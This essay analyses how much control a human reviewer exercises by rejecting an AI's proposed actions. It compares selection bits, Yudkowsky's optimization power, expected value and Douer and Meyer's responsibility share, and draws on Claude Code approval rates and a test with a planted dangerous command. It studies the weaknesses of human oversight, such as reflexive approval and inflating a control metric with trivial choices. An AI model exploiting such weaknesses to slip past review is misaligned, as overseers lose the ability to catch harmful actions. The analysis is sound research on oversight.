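# Measuring the control in a human rejection: bits of selection or difference in outcome

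## What is being measured when a person rejects one of an AI's options?

People often oversee AI systems by approving or refusing proposed actions before they are carried out. A programmer may see each command that a coding assistant is about to run, and a manager may get a shortlist of production plans. The set of one or more options that the AI presents is the *menu*, and refusing an option is a *rejection*. Information theory, decision theory and the study of causation all supply quantities that could measure how much control a person exercises over the result by rejecting an option, and these quantities can differ greatly for the same rejection.

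Suppose an AI offers eight plans, one of which would be a disaster, and a person rejects that one. Seven remain, and the AI still decides which of them will happen. The rejection narrows the choice by only about a fifth of a bit, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Yet the rejection may be the only reason the disaster did not occur.

*Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an extreme version of the puzzle. A single switch will decide whether the world survives, and you do not know whether it is set to 1 or 0. You can force it to 1, but the second law of thermodynamics then requires you to add one bit of disorder somewhere else, such as in a photon of waste heat. The disorder removed from the switch equals the disorder added to the photon, but you care a great deal about the switch and not at all about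 the photon. Yudkowsky used the example to explain how the world can improve by someone's standards while its total disorder never falls. It also shows that the number of bits in a change need not be related to how much the change matters.

### Holding a veto, using it, and choosing

The standing power to reject is a *veto*, and a person has it whether or not she uses it. An American president who signs every bill of a session holds the same veto as one who refuses a dozen. People care about the power apart from its use. In late August 1789, a crowd tried to march from Paris to Versailles over the prospect that the king would get a veto on the acts of the National Assembly. A veto can also change which options an AI offers, even if no one ever rejects one. For example, its developers might expect a reviewer to refuse a certain kind of plan and train the system not to offer it. An actual rejection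 may not be final, since Congress can override a president's veto by a two-thirds vote of both houses.

Rejecting is also different from choosing. A person who rejects one of eight plans rules out that plan but leaves open which of the other seven will happen, whereas choosing a plan settles the outcome. With only two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, and the difference grows with each option added. If nothing replaces the rejected plan, however, the rejection does determine the outcome, which is that nothing happens.

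### Bits, with coins and dice

The *bit* comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats a message as one item selected from a set of possible messages. It sets meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem and measures information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With a base-2 logarithm, each fair coin toss doubles the number of possible sequences and adds one bit, so three tosses, with eight possible sequences, give three bits. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) describes a bit as what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities, so three answers single out one item among eight.

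This measure does not depend on what the items are. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who explained Shannon's theory to general readers, pointed out in *The Mathematics of Communication* (1949) that a choice between two messages has one unit of information even if one message is the King James Bible and the other is the word "Yes". Information in this sense concerns the messages one could have sent, and only indirectly the message one did send.

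Options are seldom equally likely, which is why one needs *surprisal*, the information in one particular result. If an event had probability p and then happens, its surprisal is

s = −log₂ p bits.

A certain event has a surprisal of 0 bits, and the result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. Surprisal grows without limit as an event becomes less likely, and the surprisals of independent events add, as *Leveraged Learning* (2026) sets out. *Metric-first & entropy-first surprises* (2011) recommends the unit to ordinary citizens for comparing risks. Death from a smallpox vaccination, at one in a million, has a surprisal of about 19.9 bits, close to that of 20 heads in 20 tosses. Death from smallpox after catching it, at one in three, has a surprisal of about 1.6 bits.

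A fair die illustrates the difference in bits between choosing an option and rejecting one. Learning that the die came up six provides −log₂(1/6), or about 2.585 bits. Learning only that it did not come up six provides −log₂(5/6), or about 0.263 bits, roughly a tenth as much.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal over all possible results, weighted by probability. For the fair die it is again 2.585 bits, because all six faces are equally surprising. The lecture notes *Quantum Information Theory* (2023) use this example. Uneven odds lower entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because tossing it gives no information.

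The last of the information measures compares two sets of probabilities. The *KL divergence* (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures in bits how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

In coding terms, Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra message length when a code is designed for distribution Q but the data follow P. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (2014) calls this interpretation bereft of intuition, and a loaded die may be a clearer example. Suppose someone weights a die so that it never lands on six and the other five faces each have probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. With the fair die as the reference, the divergence is log₂(6/5), or 0.263 bits, which is also the surprisal of learning that a fair roll was not a six. Making something true by removing the alternatives changes the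 probabilities by as many bits as one would gain by learning that it was true. With the loaded die as the reference, the divergence is infinite because that die gives a six zero probability.

### Worth, default and baseline

None of these quantities depends on whether a result is good or bad. *Expected value* does. It is the average worth of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose two bets on a fair die both pay 1 on any face from one to five, but on a six one loses 10 and the other loses 10,000. Their expected values are about −0.83 and −1,666. If someone rules out the six, the intervention amounts to 0.263 bits for either bet, and each bet becomes worth 1. The expected value rises by about 1.8 for the first bet and 1,667 for the second. Any quantity computed from the probabilities alone must be the same for both bets.

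The *default* is the baseline for comparison, the probabilities with which the AI would carry out each option if the person did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several proposals for measuring goal-directed steering, builds its definitions on such a distribution and describes it as our beliefs about the outcome if we do not act, or if we take some default action. A commenter there objected that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and someone has to supply probabilities that reflect this before measuring anything. The objection matters for a real AI, because we would have to know what it would have done, and how often, if the person had said nothing.

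The *baseline* is the situation with which one compares the actual outcome. It need not be the default. Suppose a person refuses a ruinous plan and nothing happens instead. The refusal prevented ruin if the baseline is a world in which the plan went ahead, but the outcome is no different if the baseline is a world in which nobody proposed the plan.

### The menu example and the gate example

Two invented cases allow a direct comparison of the rival measures. Neither the cases nor the arithmetic comes from a published source, and the units of worth are arbitrary.

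In the *menu example*, the AI presents eight plans at once. Seven are worth 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 and 106, which average 100. The eighth is worth −100,000. If the person does nothing, the AI carries out one of the eight at random, each with probability 1/8. If the person rejects the eighth plan, the AI picks at random from the other seven, which raises the probability of each to 1/7. A person who instead picked the best plan would make a full three-bit selection and get 106, only 6 more than the average after the rejection.

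In the *gate example*, the person reviews plans one at a time. One plan in 2,000 is catastrophic, again worth −100,000, and every other plan is worth 100. The AI carries out each plan the person approves. A rejected plan is worth 0 because nothing replaces it.

| | Menu example | Gate example |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Eight plans together | One plan at a time |
| Catastrophic plans | The eighth, worth −100,000 | 1 in 2,000, worth −100,000 |
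| Other plans | 94 to 106, average 100 | 100 each |
| If the person does nothing | The AI carries out one of the eight at random | The AI carries out the plan under review |
| After a rejection | The AI picks at random from the other seven | Nothing happens, worth 0 |

Both examples assume, generously, that the person recognises a catastrophic plan on sight and never refuses a good one. They differ in how dangerous the AI is when nobody intervenes. In the menu example, the AI's unsupervised pick is worth about −12,400 on average, so no sensible person would leave it running. In the gate example, an unreviewed plan is still worth 49.95 on average, because the rare catastrophes cancel only about half of the gains from the ordinary plans. The gate example also shows the difference between having a veto and using it. A reviewer who goes through 1,000 plans has about a 61 per cent chance of meeting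 no catastrophic one. In that case she approves them all, and her decisions are the same as those of a reviewer who approves every plan without reading it.

### Why it matters which measure one picks

Much proposed human oversight works like these examples, in that the AI does the searching and the person may refuse. Whether such a system counts as under human control depends on what is measured. Suppose the AI in the menu example chose its eight plans from a million candidates. That is a selection of about 17 bits, and the person then adds a fifth of a bit. By that measure, the AI runs the system and the human step is close to a formality. But the human step was the one that mattered if control is measured by how much worse the outcome would have been without the person.

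The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI decides everything important about a project and then asks the person to pick one of eight equally good colour schemes. The pick contributes three bits, more than fifteen times what the person in the menu example contributes, but makes no difference to how good the outcome is. A developer who wanted to advertise a high degree of human control could raise the number of bits at will by offering more such choices. If a rule required "meaningful human control" without naming a measure, whoever had to comply with it could use either one.

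The effort a rejection takes also doesn't show how much it changes the outcome. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons that are equally easy to press, one of which brings about the best possible world and the other a taco. Similarly, a person may need only one click to reject the eighth plan or to choose a colour scheme.

Several families of measure quantify the person's part. *Selection bits* measure how far a choice narrows the default distribution, as the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the default. Information-based shares of responsibility estimate how much of what determined the final result of a joint decision came from the person and how much from the machine. The *outcome difference* is the expected value with the person's choice minus the expected value under some baseline. Some proposals try to combine bits and stakes in a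 single figure. *Value of information* is calculated before the result is known, and is how much better one can expect to do by deciding after a signal, such as a reviewer's verdict, than by making the best decision without it. Theories of causation offer a *degree of responsibility*, which is lower the more other things would have had to change before the act became decisive. *Attainable utility* and *empowerment* describe the person's situation after the decision. Attainable utility measures how well she could still achieve a given goal, and empowerment measures how much her actions can still influence what happens to her.

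## How many bits does a rejection carry?

"The bits in a rejection" can mean several things: how far the rejection narrows what may happen, how long a message the person has to send, how surprising it is that she rejected anything, or how good a result she reached. For a single rejection, these measures can range from less than a thousandth of a bit to infinity. Counting bits can seem like the most neutral way to measure a rejection because it requires no opinion about what a plan is worth, but the result depends on which meaning is used.

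### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky reasons that a powerful agent steers the world into states that it prefers, so its power shows in how small a target it hits. The calculation needs the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and some measure of how much room each one takes up, which can be as simple as counting them. Take the outcome that happened, count every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the total number. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that share is the *optimization power* in bits:

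OP = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one that happened).

An outcome in the top half scores at least 1 bit, and one in the top millionth scores at least about 20. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because the shares can be minute. In Yudkowsky's example, it would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the share found by counting outcomes with the default probability of doing at least as well. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes then scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

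The ranking has to be made independently of the result. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so if we inferred the tosser's preferences from the sequence that came up, every sequence would count as a 30-bit success. Similarly, a person's rejection of plan three doesn't show that the plan deserved to be rejected, and a ranking made afterwards to fit her choice would make any rejection look skilful.

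In the menu example, the best plan scores 3 bits, the next six score 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42 and 0.19, and the catastrophic plan scores 0. If the person does nothing, the AI picks at random and averages 1.09 bits. This average is above zero, even though nobody has optimized anything, because no plan can score below zero and a lucky pick can score as much as 3. If she rejects the catastrophic plan, the average over the other seven rises to 1.24 bits. Her contribution is only the increase, about 0.155 bits.

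### One menu, three counts

Counting selection bits gives a similar figure for the rejection without using the ranking. The rejection makes each surviving plan 8/7 times as likely, which is log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits.

The person also has to tell the AI which of the eight plans to reject. This takes a 3-bit message, the same length as if she were telling it which plan to carry out, because there are eight possible messages in either case. But an order to carry out a plan narrows the outcome by 3 bits, while an order to reject one narrows it by only 0.19 bits.

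| What the person does with the menu | Selection bits | Length of her message | Yudkowsky's measure, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none | 1.09 |
| Rejects the catastrophic plan | 0.19 | 3 | 1.24 |
| Rejects the best plan | 0.19 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Picks the best plan | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks the catastrophic plan | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Only Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes a wise rejection from a foolish one, but its weighting is strange. Rejecting the best plan, worth 106, lowers the average by 0.27 bits, while rejecting the catastrophic one, worth −100,000, raises it by 0.155. The logarithm is steep at the top of the ranking and nearly flat at the bottom, so the score depends far more on reaching a rare good outcome than on avoiding a disaster.

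Nothing in the table would change if the eighth plan were worth 92 instead of −100,000. Even Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the plans, and the eighth would still come last. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls this a shortcoming and looks for a way to make the number of bits reflect the stakes.

The gap between choosing and rejecting also depends on whether one takes a logarithm. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) distinguish two measures of information. One is the total probability of what a statement excludes, and the other is the statement's surprisal. Their running example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 possible results. One sentence they discuss excludes a single result, much as a rejection does.

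On the menu of eight plans, "not plan eight" excludes 1/8 of the possibilities and "plan one" excludes 7/8, so by excluded share the choice is worth seven rejections. In bits, it is worth more than fifteen. Excluded shares add when two statements exclude different possibilities, so rejecting plan eight and then plan seven excludes 1/8 plus 1/8. Bits add when the statements are independent, and these two are not. Rejecting plan eight carries 0.19 bits, and then rejecting plan seven from the remaining seven carries 0.22. Each further rejection carries more, up to a full bit when only two plans are left.

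### The more dangerous the AI, the more bits

The figure of 0.19 selection bits depends on the AI picking at random. Suppose instead that it would carry out the catastrophic plan with probability q. After the rejection, the other plans take over that probability in proportion, so the chance of each one rises by the same factor, 1/(1−q). The selection bits in the rejection are therefore

−log₂(1−q).

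A rejection carries 0.19 bits when q, the probability of the disaster, is 1/8, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and 6.6 bits when q is 0.99. The figure grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the person is then stopping something that was almost certain to happen. If training has brought q down to one in a million, the rejection carries only about 0.0000014 bits, even though the plan would be just as catastrophic. Selection bits therefore depend on how probable the disaster is, but not on how severe it would be.

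In the gate example, once the reviewer has a catastrophic plan in front of her, the AI will certainly carry it out unless she refuses, so q is 1 and her refusal has infinitely many selection bits. If the plan had even a one in a thousand chance of failing to run anyway, say because of a crash, the figure would drop to about 10 bits. One can also take the default from before the AI has produced its plan, and suppose that a rejection sends it back to produce another. The reviewer then only rules out an event with a probability of 1/2,000, which amounts to 0.0007 selection bits.

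The reviewer can only approve or reject each plan, so her answer communicates at most one bit on average, and usually less. Shannon drew the same distinction between capacity and actual use for the teletype. Its 32 symbols can carry up to five bits each, but whether they do depends on the source feeding the machine.

A perfect reviewer in the gate example uses very little of her button's capacity. Her decisions have an entropy of 0.0062 bits each, so 1,000 of them carry about 6 bits in total, or about two picks from a menu of eight. An approval has a surprisal of 0.0007 bits and a rejection 10.97 bits, about as much as eleven heads in a row. But the rejection's surprisal is that high only for someone who has not seen the plan. Anyone who had seen it, and could recognise a catastrophe as well as she can, would already know her answer and learn nothing from it.

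The number of selection bits can therefore be smaller or larger than the length of the message. In the menu example, the person sends 3 bits and narrows the outcome by 0.19 bits. In the gate example, she sends at most 1 bit by pressing one of two buttons, and her refusal prevents an outcome that was otherwise certain.

### Approval rates in bits

Approval rates have been published for at least one widely used system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. The entropy of a decision is 0.37 bits at the earlier rate and 0.19 bits at the later one, which by coincidence is nearly the same as the selection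 bits in the menu example. At the 97 per cent rate, a single rejection has a surprisal of 5.06 bits.

Anthropic reports that people reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Each decision therefore carries 0.965 bits on average, close to the one-bit maximum for a two-way answer. A programmer passes on about 19 bits by deciding on twenty plans, as many as she would by answering a hundred permission requests.

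These figures are upper limits. The calculation treats every request alike, but someone who knows that a request is for a routine command can predict the answer better than the average suggests. The rates also cover only the requests that users still see. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Nobody makes a decision about those commands when they run, so they contribute no bits at that point.

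Low entropy can come from inattention, and Anthropic thinks that many users approve by reflex, but it can also come from having almost nothing to refuse. That is why the perfect reviewer in the gate example has a far lower entropy still. A reviewer who rejected 3 per cent of the same plans at random would stop only 3 per cent of the catastrophes, yet her decisions would carry 0.19 bits each, about thirty times as much as the perfect reviewer's. Tossing a coin for every plan would give the maximum of one bit. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are, whether they come from judgement or noise. The information-based shares of responsibility use a narrower quantity, which counts only the information that the person's answers have in common with another variable.

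One experiment shows that the approval rate reveals little about judgement. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic cites the study in support of the automated reviewer that it was making the default. Even so, it is hard to explain so few rejections by the setting alone. The entropy of the testers' decisions about the dangerous command was 0.57 bits, three times the figure for everyday requests, but it would have been zero if every tester had rejected the command.

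### What bits are good for

The most practical advantage of bits is that they require little information about values. Selection bits need none, and Yudkowsky's measure needs only a ranking. Two people who disagree about whether a disaster is worth −1,000 or −100,000 will both rank it last and compute the same number. A plan that someone regards as infinitely bad causes no difficulty, though it would make any average of values unusable. The entropies for Claude Code come from approval rates alone, without anyone judging what the commands would have done.

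Bits also add up across steps, so we can calculate how much each step contributes to a whole process. Take the AI's search through a million initially equally likely candidates again. The AI's cut to eight plans contributes 16.93 bits, the person's rejection 0.19, and the AI's final pick from the remaining seven 2.81. The total is 19.93 bits, the amount needed to single out one candidate in a million. The person supplied about 1 per cent of the narrowing.

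The total does not depend on the order of the steps, but the person's share does. If she had struck out the same plan for the same reason from the full list of a million before the AI began its search, her share would have been about 0.0000014 bits. Coming last, when few plans remain, makes her contribution look more than a hundred thousand times as large. Any percentage split of the work therefore depends partly on who went first.

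Still, the account shows where the searching took place, which can't be seen from the outcome alone. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar point in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, where he describes art as the result of a great many choices. By Chiang's rough count, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, and someone who writes a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred, so the AI has to fill in the rest. Chiang counts choices rather than bits, but a person who rejects one plan in eight is in much the same position, because most of what is specific about the plan that goes ahead came from somewhere else, however important her refusal was.

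Bits do not measure effort, though. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials it took to reach a result. Another distinguished power, the effect observed regardless of how the search works, from effort, which depends entirely on the search method. Rejecting plan eight carries 0.19 bits whether the reviewer spends a day establishing that it is catastrophic or sees it at a glance.

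It can also be unclear how often to count a decision. Yudkowsky remarks that programming the chess computer Deep Blue took a one-time effort, whereas the machine had to find good moves afresh in every game. Similarly, a user who writes one rule forbidding a type of command makes a single choice, but the rule may then block a thousand commands. If we count bits only for her choice, she exercised a little control once, but if we count them for every blocked command, she exercises control each time the rule blocks one, without deciding anything further.

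### Whose default?

Every count of selection bits starts from the default, and a common objection is that the default exists only in the observer's mind. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it strange that learning more about how an agent works should make its results less optimized. On this view, someone who knew everything would never be surprised and so would never find an optimizer. Applied to a rejection, the objection is that the person was always going to refuse the eighth plan. Anyone who knew that would have given the plan a probability of zero from the start, and her refusal would have carried no bits.

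Another participant replied with the example of a room-tidying robot. Suppose its builder gives the room only one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, that scores 11 bits, even if the builder knew exactly what the robot would do. The bits come from the difference between the world with the robot and the world without it, so the score rises as the builder becomes surer that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy. The same holds for the reviewer. The default describes what the AI would do without her, so her own predictability doesn't affect the score.

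The reply answers the charge that the bits vanish with knowledge, but it doesn't make the default objective. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that people use their own baselines. A solution that is obvious to a human seems to count for little, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. If the default is what an average reviewer would have done, refusing an obvious catastrophe carries almost no bits. If the default is an AI with no reviewer, q determines how many bits the refusal carries.

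Giving up the default would not help. One commenter concluded that a measure without an explicit default tends to contain a hidden one. He imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either continue unbroken or break in one of a vast number of ways. If one simply counts the outcomes, anything that leaves physics alone looks like a superb optimizer. He compared this problem to the dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians. In some cases, such as the fair die, everybody can agree that the outcomes are equally likely.

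In other cases one can try to measure the default. The participant who described the robot suggested a controlled experiment that would record what happens in the messy room with the robot, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without it. For an AI, one could run it many times on the same task in an isolated environment, with nobody reviewing its plans, and count how often it does something catastrophic. Sessions that skip permission requests already provide a rough version of this record, though users may skip the requests mainly for tasks they consider safe.

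Rare catastrophes take many runs to find. In 2,000 unsupervised runs of the AI in the gate example, there is a 37 per cent chance that no catastrophic plan appears. In that case, an observer who estimated the default directly from those runs would give such a plan a probability of zero and conclude that a reviewer who rules it out contributes no bits.

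## What share of a joint decision is the person's?

If a reviewer always follows the AI's recommendation to approve or reject, anyone who has seen the recommendations can predict her decisions, even though each may carry up to one bit for someone who hasn't. Measuring what she adds therefore requires removing what the AI had already settled. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to do this. Douer and Meyer had autonomous weapons in mind, and wanted to know whether keeping a human in the loop gives that person any real part in what happens. By responsibility they mean a person's actual causal contribution to the outcome, not her official duties or legal liability.

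### Computing the share

In the ResQu model, a person and a machine each gather information, work out what situation they are facing and select an action. The system then carries out a final action, Z, which may depend on both selections. The calculation starts with the entropy of Z. Next comes the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, inferred and selected, written together as Y. This remainder is the *conditional entropy*, H(Z|Y). Douer and Meyer assume that nothing random happens inside the combined system, so the remaining uncertainty can come only from the person. Her share is the ratio of the two:

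share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Suppose an AI recommends approving half of all plans and rejecting the other half, and a reviewer follows its advice nine times in ten, whichever way it goes. Her decisions have an entropy of 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her decision remain, so her share is 47 per cent, even though she overrules the AI in only 10 per cent of decisions. A reviewer who ignores the recommendations has a share of 100 per cent. One who always follows them has a share of zero, and so does one who always does the opposite, because in both cases the recommendation predicts the decision perfectly.

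The other 53 per cent is information that the reviewer's decisions have in common with the AI's recommendations. The model leaves all of it out of her share, but it is not the AI's share in the same sense. If the reviewer has the final word, her choice settles the action, so someone who knows her choice has no uncertainty left about it. The same formula with the roles reversed would therefore give the AI a share of 0.

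### How ability affects the share

To predict how much a rational person would rely on a machine, Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart. In their example, the observer must distinguish targets from objects that resemble them. Each object gives a reading, and the readings for the two kinds of object form overlapping bell curves, with targets higher on average. The *detection sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the readings are useless. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, an observer with a d′ of 1 is right about 69 per cent of the time, and one with a d′ of 2.3 about 87 per cent.

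The person has her own reading and also sees the machine's output. She should accept weaker evidence of her own when the machine indicates a target, and require stronger evidence when it doesn't. This gives her two cut-offs, which should be further apart the better the machine is. When they are very far apart, her own reading hardly ever changes the decision.

In the main calculation, one object in five is a target, and the person and the machine agree on how bad each kind of error is. The person's share is below 20 per cent when the machine's d′ is more than double hers, and close to 0 when it is more than triple. When the machine's d′ is less than a third of hers, her share is almost 100 per cent. When the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent if both have a high d′ and 60 to 80 per cent if both have a low one, because a poor machine's verdict gives her little reason to change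 her mind.

A person's share of a joint decision rises when she and the machine weigh errors differently. If the machine's d′ is three times hers, her share would normally be less than 10 per cent. If they weigh errors so differently that their decision criteria differ by a factor of more than ten, her share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent, because she relies less on the machine when they disagree in this way, even though it is better at telling the cases apart.

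Douer and Meyer also find that the operator's share can be the same whether a weapon waits for her authorisation or fires unless she aborts, because she receives the same information and her decision settles the outcome in both designs. This holds only if she really decides every case and has time to do so. If she falls asleep, a weapon that needs her authorisation won't fire, but one that fires unless she aborts will take every shot.

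These figures describe a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model further, calls this person's share the optimal level of responsibility, meaning only the share a person has when making the best decisions. A higher share is not better in itself, as the first laboratory test showed.

### Sixty students and a factory

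*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, acted as quality inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A small square showed an automatic aid's classification, red for defective or green for intact. The student then accepted or rejected the item. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

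Half of the students saw lengths that overlapped heavily, which gave them a d′ of 1, and the other half saw lengths that gave them a d′ of 2.3. Each student did 100 trials with an aid whose d′ was 1 and 100 with an aid whose d′ was 2.3. The first 50 trials with each aid were practice. The experimenters computed each student's share from her decisions and compared it with the model's prediction. They also computed a combined d′, which measures how well the student and the aid together told the items apart.

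| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Best combined d′ | Achieved combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The shares fell with a better aid and rose with a better student, as predicted. Three of the four were within 13 percentage points of the prediction. The exception was the less accurate students with the accurate aid, who took nearly four times the share predicted for a rational person. This extra influence made their decisions worse. Their combined d′ was 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square.

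From the experiment's settings, we can calculate that a rational student in that group would overrule the aid only about once in 64 trials, which gives the predicted 12 per cent. The second experiment repeated this condition and reported the students' average cut-offs. A student with those cut-offs would overrule the aid about once in ten trials, and about six in ten of those changes would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses expected loss, rather than shares, to evaluate the decisions of a person who has an AI's advice. By that standard, the students' extra influence made their decisions worse.

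### An aid with other priorities

The second experiment tested the prediction that people should rely less on an aid that weighs errors differently from how they do. Thirty students, all with a d′ of 1, worked with two aids that both had a d′ of 2.3. One aid was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it showed red for 99.6 per cent of defective items and 65 per cent of intact ones.

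With the matching aid, the predicted share was again 12 per cent and the measured share 43 per cent, close to the 46 per cent in the first experiment. With the over-cautious aid, the predicted share was 73 per cent and the measured share 85 per cent. Only about half of the items marked red were defective, so a red square was weak evidence and the students were right to rely on their own eyes. But a green square was correct 99 per cent of the time, and the students largely disregarded it too. Their combined d′ was 1.0, no better than they could have managed without any aid, although 1.4 was possible.

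The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the less accurate students gave themselves 2.5 with the accurate aid and 4.3 with the poor one, and the more accurate students gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares, and the measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the predicted ones. Douer and Meyer conclude that the model can predict both behaviour and perceptions. However, a correlation shows only that two sets of figures rise and fall together, and one group took almost four times the share that the model predicted.

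The students' ratings depended most on how good they thought the aid was, and less on how much they actually contributed. They also rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves. This suggests that an operator's impression of how much control she has would be weak evidence in an inquiry, since it partly reflects her opinion of the machine. The experimenters caution that the students' simple task, with its immediate feedback, may not represent complex work with real systems.

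### After a single event

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people who ignore a warning should always have to resign if something then goes wrong. The original share can't settle this because it is an average over many decisions, and a single event shows only one value of each variable, too little to estimate an entropy.

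They chose an average deliberately. In their 2018 paper, they considered the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation, but rejected it for system design because it applies in hindsight to one known set of actions with one known result. A designer needs to know what a person will contribute on average under uncertainty. They added that people and machines usually do interlocking parts of a task, so neither simply substitutes for the other.

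The 2023 paper therefore introduces two other measures for single events. One is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares the probabilities she should have assigned given the machine's evidence alone, her own evidence alone, and both together. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions. Her share is the distance from the combined belief to the machine-only belief, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from the combined belief to the belief based on her evidence alone.

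The other measure is the reasonableness of her action. It equals e (about 2.718) raised to a power, which is the expected value of her action minus that of the best action open to her. The best action scores 1, and a far worse one scores nearly 0.

In the paper's worked example, a machine with a d′ of 2 reports a signal, and a person with a d′ of 1.5 gets a reading that strongly suggests noise. The probability of a signal is 72 per cent on the machine's evidence alone, 1 per cent on hers alone, and 8 per cent on both together. On the paper's distance measure, the combined result is 0.58 from the machine's and 0.16 from hers, so her share is 79 per cent, even though the machine is the better detector. She rejects the alert, is wrong, and loses 20 points. But on the combined evidence rejecting was worth 7.6 points on average and accepting −8.4, so her decision scores 1 for reasonableness. The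 score separates a bad decision from bad luck, which an inquiry after a disaster may find hard to do.

However, the reasonableness score depends on the units of worth. The gap of 16 points gives the worse action a score of about one in nine million. Counting the same payoffs in hundreds of points reduces the gap to 0.16 and raises the score to 0.85. In the gate example, knowingly approving a catastrophic plan scores almost 0 when the catastrophe is worth −100,000, but 0.37 if we count that amount as one unit.

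### The share at the gate

In the gate example, the AI submits its plans without flagging any as dangerous. If Y stands for its flags, Y never varies, so knowing it doesn't help predict the reviewer's answers. The two entropies are therefore equal and the share is 1. For the perfect reviewer, this is 0.0062 bits divided by 0.0062 bits. A careless reviewer who misses half the catastrophic plans also has a share of 1, and so does one who rejects 3 per cent of plans at random. For a reviewer who approves everything, the share is undefined (0 divided by 0), because the final action never varies.

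Now suppose the AI learns to show an accurate warning light beside each catastrophic plan, but still carries out whatever the reviewer approves. The perfect reviewer rejects the same plans as before, and each would still go ahead without her rejection, but her share falls from 1 to 0 because her answers can be predicted from the light. The random reviewer keeps a share of 1. A well-known example in the debate about weapons has the same structure. An operator sits in an isolated room and authorises a shot whenever a light goes on. Douer and Meyer call her responsibility insignificant because the light is her only source of information. That is fair to the operator, but the perfect reviewer could see the danger for herself. The formula gives the same share to a person who obeys a light and one who independently agrees with it.

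The reviewer's share could be 0 even without a light. The general formula is based on how uncertain her answer remains once we know everything the machine computed, including the action it selected. In the gate example, that action is the plan itself, and anyone who knew the plan and could recognise a catastrophe would know the perfect reviewer's answer in advance. Her share is therefore 0 if the plan's content counts as something the machine computed, and 1 if it doesn't.

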